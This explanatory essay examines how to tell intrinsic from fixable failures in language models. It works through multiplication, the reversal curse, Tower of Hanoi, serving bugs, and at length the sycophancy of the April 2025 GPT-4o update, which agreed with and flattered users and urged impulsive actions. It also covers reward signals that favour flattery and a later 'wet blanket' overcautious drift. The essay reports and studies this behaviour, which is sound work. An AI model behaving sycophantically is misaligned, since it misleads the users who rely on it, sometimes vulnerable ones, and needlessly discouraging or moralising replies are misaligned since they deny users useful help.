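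To see where the difficulty lies, number the digits of each number from the right, starting at 0. Let a_i and b_j be digits of the two numbers and c_k a digit of their product. The method taught in schools amounts to

s_k = the sum of a_i · b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1)

c_k = the last digit of ĉ_k

r_k = ĉ_k divided by 10, rounded down.

Here s_k is the sum of the single-digit products that belong in column k, r_k is the amount carried to the next column, and ĉ_k is s_k plus the carry from the previous column. Nothing is carried into column 0.

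For 12 × 34, column 0 contains 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8 and the carry is 0. Column 1 contains 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. Column 2 contains 1 × 3 = 3, and adding the carry gives 4, so the answer is 408.

In a four-digit by four-digit multiplication, column 3 adds four products and a carry that depends on another six. A model that answers immediately has to combine all ten to be sure of the digit c_3, but it needs only one product for c_0. The answer's leading digit is easier than its position suggests, because the leading digits of the two numbers mostly determine it.

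Bai and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplication problems in the ordinary way. It got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole products. Going through the training data 60 times instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer model did no better.

They then measured the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, separately for each digit. The model quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leading one, and later learned c_2. Its loss on c_3 through c_6 stopped falling while still high. Only these four digits were left to learn from, but no small change to the weights reduced their loss. Researchers call such a point a local optimum. A much better set of weights may exist, but the model can't reach it by small improvements.

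Bai and colleagues showed that a better set of weights existed by training the same two-layer model on the same problems with the working written out. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. The finished model answered immediately and got all 1,000 test products right. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected those needed for each column.

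This is a clear counterexample to the idea that the model's architecture or size caused the failure. It also shows that the failure came from one path through training and does not occur at every optimum of the objective.

In a second repair, Bai and colleagues left out the written working and added a training signal. At each digit, the model also had to produce an internal state from which a simple formula could recover the column total ĉ_k. The full loss was

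L = L_LM + λ · L_aux,

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, L_aux measures the error in the column totals and λ sets how much that error counts. With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy.

Both repairs gave the model information about how to multiply, which Bai and colleagues could supply because they already knew the method. A developer who doesn't know how to solve a task can't easily construct such a hint. The experiments also used tiny models trained only on four-digit multiplication, and a larger model may get further without hints. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that levelled off at 95% accuracy, which would still be too low if only 2% errors were tolerated.

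Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on input digits far away. Wei disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (March 2026), arguing that these distances come from writing the two numbers in a single line and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself.

Wei placed the numbers on a grid with one cell for each product of two digits, a_i · b_j. On this grid, every step of long multiplication either moves a value to a neighbouring cell or carries it to the next row. A network with only 321 weights, which updated each cell from the cells around it, learned these steps from binary numbers of up to six digits. It then got every test product right for numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits, or about 1,230 decimal digits. On the same grid, five other designs, three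 of them transformers, learned each step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger numbers.

Wei's grid already contained the single-digit products, and Wei trained the network on the correct result of every step, so the network was taught the school method rather than discovering it. Wei also tested only binary numbers. The experiment is still good evidence that multiplication doesn't require long-range dependencies, and neither it nor Bai and colleagues' study supports the original verdict. Bai and colleagues' repairs are more useful to a developer who has to keep the transformer, while one who can change the architecture could use Wei's approach instead.

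### The reversal curse

The reversal curse seems to follow more directly from the training objective. Training a model to predict "Alice's husband is Bob" from left to right teaches it to produce "Bob" after "Alice", but not "Alice" after "Bob". A larger training set doesn't necessarily help, because many facts appear only once or twice, often in only one order.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used every training text twice, once as written and once in reverse. Reversing a text word by word scrambles the names, so their more successful versions reversed the order of longer chunks and kept the words inside each chunk in their original order. The table shows how a model with 7 billion weights did on invented facts it had seen in only one order.

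| Order in training | Question | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Who fits this description? | 0% | 99% |
| Description, then name | What is the description of this person? | 4% | 70% |

Accuracy in the original direction changed by two or three points. The 1% failure rate for names is within a 2% tolerance, so the reversal curse is a fixable defect in this narrow setting if developers are allowed to add reversed text.

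Results on real facts were much weaker. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch and asked them to name a celebrity given the name of the celebrity's parent. Reverse training raised accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6%. The models were small and had no fine-tuning, so low scores were likely anyway.

In a test on invented biographies, a model given reverse training could name a person from six details 99% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to produce it from all of them together.

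Reverse training leaves open whether a model can answer the reversed question without seeing reversed text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tested this with a Llama model of one billion weights and 100 randomly matched couples. When they trained it only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob", it got almost none of the reversed questions right. They then trained it on three kinds of statement:

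- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then named Bob's wife correctly about half the time, although no training statement paired the question about Bob's wife with the answer.

Ma and colleagues explain this with a proof about a one-layer transformer. Its weights form a table that links each name in a question to each possible answer. Training on husbands fills in the links from Alice to Bob but leaves the links from Bob to Alice uninformative. The added statements, which they call an identity bridge, also require links from each name to itself. Training tends toward the simplest table that fits all the statements, and that table includes the right links from Bob to Alice. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband".

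The added statements nearly contain the answer, since replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" in the second one gives the reversed fact. The model therefore only had to make one substitution, which is easier than working out the reverse from the original fact alone. When Ma and colleagues used the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to answer the reversed questions.

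Part of the remaining failure comes from a shortcut. In the second statement, the answer repeats a name from the question, so a model can fit the statement by copying that name, which leads to the answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The model learned this shortcut within a few training steps, mostly lost it, and then slowly began to relearn it.

Accuracy also fell sharply as the names got longer, from nearly 100% when each name was a single token to about 50% with two tokens and 10% with three. The single-token names were numbers such as 34, and the proof covers only names of this kind. A better training method might fix the failures on longer names, or the failures might come from a limit that the proof doesn't cover. Ma and colleagues leave the question open.

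The experiment shows that a left-to-right model can answer a reversed question without training on the reversed fact. But the identity bridge isn't yet a practical fix, because a 50% failure rate is too high for almost any use.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

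In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this and three other puzzles to test models trained to reason before answering. They reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero on larger ones. On Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The models also reasoned less as they approached that point, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

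The failure thus appeared in models from three companies and persisted after a targeted repair. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers". The title of a Communications of the ACM article, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, shows how some readers interpreted the result.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test had caused many of the failures. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the original test counted these cases as failures.

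Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks. They usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran few trials. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens.

Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment. The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. But its point about River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

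The objection about length doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with ten. A model that had only stopped early would have written a correct but incomplete list of moves.

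### Small errors in long solutions

A sudden collapse can come from small errors that accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all m moves right with probability q^m.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

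A model that gets 99% of individual moves right will solve most five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles but fail nearly all eight-disk ones, because the longer solutions give small errors more chances to accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation. The researchers scrambled the labels on ten disks so that models could not rely on a memorised solution, then asked for the first part of the move list. Accuracy collapsed as the requested part grew longer, matching a formula for accumulating small errors.

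Shojaee and colleagues had considered a related explanation, that the random choice of tokens causes the mistakes. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, and it still failed at eight disks. That rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model's most likely token can still be wrong. Constant accuracy per move doesn't fit all of their results either, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

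*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) is one of two replications that changed the format of the answer. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently on Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks or more. But on River Crossing, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the researchers included only solvable cases. The hardest cases were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

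In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve a simulated puzzle one move at a time. The simulation blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one, so the models didn't have to track it themselves. They collapsed even earlier than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning to the same positions. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, but the looping suggests that some models also had trouble choosing moves.

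Other ways of dividing up the task look more promising. *LEAD* (2026) describes giving the model the best strategy and only the current position, then asking for one move and the resulting position. This lets researchers separate bad moves from mistakes in tracking the disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used Hanoi as its test, which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. Even at 99.99% accuracy per move, a single uncorrected run of that length would almost certainly fail.

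The test was at fault for the failures on the unsolvable River Crossing cases and the longest Hanoi puzzles. The failures at eight disks were real, at least for those models when they had to list the moves themselves. Whether those failures count as intrinsic depends on which capability is being measured. If it is the ability to solve the puzzle by any means, writing a program is a good repair. Shojaee and colleagues reject that repair because they want to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself, much as a mathematics exam might forbid software.

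Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at block-stacking problems, which resemble another of Apple's puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, including Hanoi, and reports that performance still collapses sharply on puzzles with long solutions. Hanoi scores for models from late 2026 are hard to find.

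### Checks for undertraining

Changing the answer format is the easiest check because it requires no training. Investigators can ask for a program instead of a list, let the model write out its working, divide a long answer into parts or split an unusual word into familiar tokens. If the model then succeeds, it already had at least part of the ability. Investigators must still decide whether the new format tests the same capability, since writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is different from carrying out the moves.

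Developers with access to the training process can measure the loss on the failing cases alone. An average over all cases would have hidden the four digits on which the multiplication model was stuck. If the loss on the failing cases is still falling, the model may only need more training. If it has levelled off while other cases are nearly perfect, the model may be at a local optimum. The cases must include the questions the model fails. Ma and colleagues' model reached almost zero loss on statements about husbands while still failing every question about wives.

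Adding data can show that a model failed because it had too few examples, but the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Reversed text often fixes the reversal curse, but more statements in the original order don't. Training settings also matter. When Ma and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, accuracy on reversed questions ranged from 12% to 55%. A developer who tried only the worst setting might have abandoned a repair that partly works.

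The strongest evidence that a failure was wrongly judged intrinsic is a model that succeeds after different training or with a different design. This evidence is most informative when little else has changed, as with the two-layer models that learned multiplication. Sometimes the model that succeeds is a larger one, and results from larger models overturned several early conclusions about inverse scaling.

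Investigators should first confirm that the task has a solution and that the answer fits within the model's output limit. An ordinary search program could have found the impossible River Crossing cases before anyone gave them to a model.

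## Applying the criteria together after an incident

Investigators misjudged long multiplication on several criteria at once, because the same training method caused both the recurrence and the failed repair. Anyone who combines the four criteria therefore needs a way to avoid counting one cause several times.

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. For a model failure, it is

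LR = P(result, if the failure is intrinsic) / P(result, if the failure is fixable).

A ratio above 1 favours "intrinsic" and a ratio below 1 favours "fixable". By Bayes' rule, investigators multiply the odds they started with by the ratio for each result:

new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃.

This is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the failure is intrinsic.

In an invented example, the odds that a failure is intrinsic start at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The failure rate stays level as models grow (a likelihood ratio of 2), the failure survives a targeted repair (2), and it recurs in models from several developers (3). If these results are independent, the combined ratio is 12 and the odds become 4 to 1. But if all the models came from the same training recipe, and that recipe explains all three results, the results may together count only as much as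 the strongest one. In that case, the odds are 1 to 1.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Combined ratio | Odds that the failure is intrinsic | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Three independent results | 12 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three results with one shared cause | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three independent results and a clean counterexample | 0.06 | 1 to 50 | 2% |

With perfect measurement, a clean counterexample would have a ratio of zero, so it would outweigh everything else. The last row allows for error by assuming a 0.1% chance that a model with the failure passes the test anyway, and a 20% chance of finding a genuine counterexample if the failure is fixable. That gives a ratio of 1/200.

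Investigators usually have to estimate the ratios, but simple reasoning constrains the estimates. An intrinsic failure survives every permitted repair, so the numerator for a failed repair is 1. If the repair had a 50% chance of curing a fixable failure, the ratio is 1/0.5, or 2. If it had only a 10% chance, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. For recurrence, suppose again that a fifth of training recipes would avoid a fixable failure. The ratio for nine failing models is then about 7.5 if they are independent, but only about 1.6 if they are equivalent to two independent ones.

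Investigators should write these estimates down before running the tests. If reasonable changes to the estimates would change which explanation is more likely, the evidence doesn't support a verdict yet.

### What to check first

Some checks take an afternoon and others take weeks of training. A sensible order is to rule out faults in the software that serves the model, reproduce the failure, look for a clean counterexample, and only then run the training tests.

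Serving software comes first because it can make an unchanged model look worse. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of degraded answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem, which traced the complaints to three separate bugs:

- A routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.
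- A misconfiguration on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.
- A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, disrupted Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. The timing was also confusing, because one bug began on 5 August but its impact grew only from 29 August, according to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident.

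Several models of different sizes got worse within the same few weeks, but they shared the serving system. An investigator who went straight to the four criteria could have mistaken this for recurrence, and retraining the models would have wasted money. A better check is to run the same weights on the same prompts on each platform, because the weights can't explain a difference between platforms.

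Anthropic had a similar episode in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes: the company had lowered the default reasoning effort, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, and a new instruction told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. The same models were unaffected when developers used them directly through Anthropic's API, which suggested that the fault was in the product built around the models.

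Reproducing the failure was harder. Anthropic's tests initially missed all three problems, and two unrelated internal changes helped hide the bug that discarded reasoning. A test on fresh sessions could not have found that bug. Investigators therefore need to copy the conditions users had, including the software version, settings and session length. To find the harmful instruction, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured each one's effect. On one test, the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

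Once the failure reproduces reliably, the easiest place to look for a counterexample is the previous version of the same model, followed by the same model with different settings and models from other developers. These comparisons only require running the prompts. Changing the training objective, repeating the training with new seeds and attempting a targeted repair all take far more resources, and a good counterexample often shows which of them is worth trying.

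### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o is a good case for this procedure because the company published two accounts of what went wrong. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

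OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not specifically flag sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on these results over the expert testers' impressions. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

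Those users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. If people tend to like flattery, they will tend to approve of a flattering model. The test therefore could not distinguish a better model from a more sycophantic one, and its likelihood ratio on that question was close to 1.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter account, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the later, more specific account, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

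An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to this. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

Training favours the flattering answer when the weight w is above one third. If w starts at 0.1, a change that adds 0.15 raises it to 0.25, and training still favours the honest answer. A second such change raises w to 0.4, and training then favours the flattering answer. Testing each change on its own would not have revealed this.

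Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

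The restored version of GPT-4o showed that the model's abilities didn't require this much flattery. It came from the same company, served the same users and, according to OpenAI, gave more balanced answers. The excess flattery was therefore a fixable defect. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't show which change was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the update several times, leaving out the user ratings in one run, the memory changes in another and both in a third. Neither account reports such an experiment, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

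The old GPT-4o was less sycophantic than the update, but restoring it left open whether it was still sycophantic to some degree.

### Does sycophancy follow from the training objective?

Investigators have to apply all four criteria to the wider tendency. The best-known evidence on the objective comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose between pairs of answers, a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

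Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 such pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label how the answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

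A preference model trained partly on those data had a clearer weakness. When a user stated a misconception, the model rated a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favored the correction if it explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

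However, optimising against this preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning started, so earlier training must have contributed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give reason to think that human preferences are a smaller part of the cause than many people assumed. They compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues also used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. That gap is 10.6 points, and the smallest gap among the three datasets was only 1.5 points.

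Many of the larger gaps came from cases where the user was right. On invalid moral claims, the gap depended heavily on who was judging. It was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on models, but −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture values from five countries. Because not everyone reliably prefers flattery, a developer can reduce the pressure toward it by choosing different data.

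Many developers now use a language model for some of the grading, and its instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained a small Llama model on instructions that emphasised the value and, separately, on instructions that emphasised its opposite.

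Only the reward changed in this experiment, as the test of the objective requires. For all 20 values, emphasis produced more inappropriate agreement, 39.9% on average against 36.9%. The gap of 3 points was still growing when training ended. But the researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, and 20 values chosen at random shifted the rate in both directions. The model also agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time whatever the instructions, so most of its sycophancy must have come from somewhere else.

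A theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-reward answers. A developer can check for this before training by sampling answers from the model, scoring them with the reward and counting how many of the top ones are sycophantic. The increase depends on the particular reward and starting model, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one under a reward that ranks honest answers higher.

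### Changes with size

The evidence on whether larger models are more sycophantic is mixed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites earlier studies in which they were, but several newer results suggest the opposite. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion about the answer. Larger models were less likely to abandon a right answer for a user's wrong one, although every model was swayed to some extent. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that sycophancy on medical questions declined clearly with size among Qwen 3 models and less clearly among Llama 3 models.

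On hard mathematics, though, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 followed a wrong hint in 8 of 100 problems and GPT-3.5 in none. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model needs some skill to construct a plausible route to a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 followed hints 24% to 32% of the time on easier problems, so its zero on the hard ones is not a clean counterexample. Comparing the models only on hard problems would wrongly suggest that models become sycophantic as they become more capable.

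These results don't support a strong verdict in either direction. They do suggest that developers shouldn't wait for larger models to cure the failure.

Seo and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on how the user worded the opinion. When the user wrote "we think" and presented a wrong answer as one the model shared, average accuracy was 28%, which was 29 points lower than with no opinion. No other wording lowered it by more than 16 points. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be an expert. A developer who tests a repair only on the usual "I think the answer is X" could easily miss much of the remaining failure.

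### Recurrence across developers

Sycophancy is widespread among AI models. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from three companies. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had people discuss economic decisions with a chatbot and found that it gave 63% more arguments for the option the user was leaning towards than against it. They then sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the original chatbot, and newer models were no worse than older ones.

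These 102 models are far from independent cases, because developers use similar post-training methods. The failure may even pass from one model to another through data that look harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a student model trained on pairs of answers written by two other models. The student became more sycophantic, even though agreement appeared in only 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time.

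Two companies that generate training data with the same models could therefore end up with the same failure, even if both remove every flattering example.

The differences between models are more informative. Without a user profile, the rates in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test ranged from 47.88% down to 0.18% (about six of the 3,298 messages). The best result, from a set of capable commercial models, is far below a tolerance of 2%.

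However, it falls a little short of a clean counterexample. The test messages included no claims that were simply valid, so a model that disputed everything would have scored 0%. A useful assistant also has to accept a correction when the user is right. The automatic grader's results differed from human judgments on about 8% of the examples used to check it, so a rate this close to zero is uncertain. Giving the same models a set of correct claims and having people grade a sample of the answers would settle most of these doubts with little effort.

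### Repairs up to 2026

OpenAI changed the reward for its next major model by scoring answers for sycophancy during training and using the scores as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model.

Testing a model on a score similar to the one it was trained on can exaggerate a repair, so the early results from real use are more persuasive. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not have caused the whole reduction.

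Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt at a narrower repair. It reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back. Anthropic built training scenarios from the ways users pushed back, and had another copy of Claude grade the responses.

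To test the result, Anthropic gave its new models the beginnings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other kinds of guidance too, which suggests that the repair wasn't limited to one topic. Anthropic points out that many things changed between the two models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new data. It also chose difficult conversations for the test, so halving the rate there doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5%.

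Repairs can also go too far. Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but Anthropic recorded a slight increase in what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed this increase.

### A verdict for each description

The four criteria give different answers depending on which failure the investigator has in mind:

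| Description of the failure | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became more flattering after the April update | The previous version behaved better | Fixable, and fixed by the rollback |
| Models endorse claims that they should correct | Changed rewards reduced it, and one model was below 1% on a demanding test | Probably fixable at a tolerance of a few per cent, if the model still agrees with users who are right |
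| Models sometimes lean towards the user's view | Every model in several large tests did so | Unsettled, and partly a dispute about what counts as a failure |

The middle row applies only if the company is allowed to change the reward. If a company insisted on training mainly for immediate user approval, sycophancy might keep coming back, because the reward would favour flattery whenever users did. Under that restriction, the failure could reasonably count as intrinsic, even though another company could repair it.

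The last row can't have a definite answer without a clearer standard. If someone asks for help with a decision that depends on their own preferences, giving more weight to the option they favour may be good advice. A model that completely ignored users' views would give worse advice on such decisions, so some responsiveness to those views is part of the capability.

### The cost of each mistake

A developer can err in two ways. It can abandon a repair that would have worked, or it can release a system again and see the failure return. Let a be the cost of the first mistake, b the cost of the second, and q the probability that the failure is intrinsic. Releasing the repaired system has the lower expected cost when

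q · b < (1 − q) · a,

which is the same as requiring the odds that the failure is intrinsic, q/(1 − q), to be below a/b.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should release the system whenever the failure is more likely to be fixable than not. If a recurrence would be ten times as bad as the other mistake, the odds that the failure is intrinsic must be below 1 to 10 before release. The invented example started at odds of 1 to 3, which would be too high even though the failure is probably fixable.

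Sycophancy shows that abandoning a repair can leave users worse off. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI could have concluded from the human preference data and the many sycophantic models that a helpful chatbot will inevitably flatter, and stopped trying to fix it. Its users would then have missed whatever part of the later 69% to 75% reduction in sycophancy came from the new reward.

The harm from a recurrence is harder to estimate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, sycophantic advice did less damage than most experts expected. The advice brought people with opposing leanings closer together, and prompting the chatbot to be much more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't eliminate it. Users also found the more sycophantic version less useful, so companies may have less commercial reason to increase flattery than the thumbs-up ratings suggest.

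But those results are averages over decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. We can learn little from them about the people for whom a sycophantic chatbot is most dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident followed a New York Times article about users whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". OpenAI listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns. When a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, a harm too rare to show up in an experiment with 1,500 participants can still affect many people.

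Developers can often reduce b, the harm from a recurrence, instead of waiting for better evidence about q. For prompt injection, they can limit what the agent is allowed to do. For sycophancy in a chatbot, they can release the repaired model to a small share of users, measure sycophancy in those users' conversations, and keep the old version ready to restore. If these precautions reduce b from ten times a to twice a, the threshold rises from odds of 1:10 to 1:2. A failure with 1:3 odds of being intrinsic would then be worth another attempt at repair.
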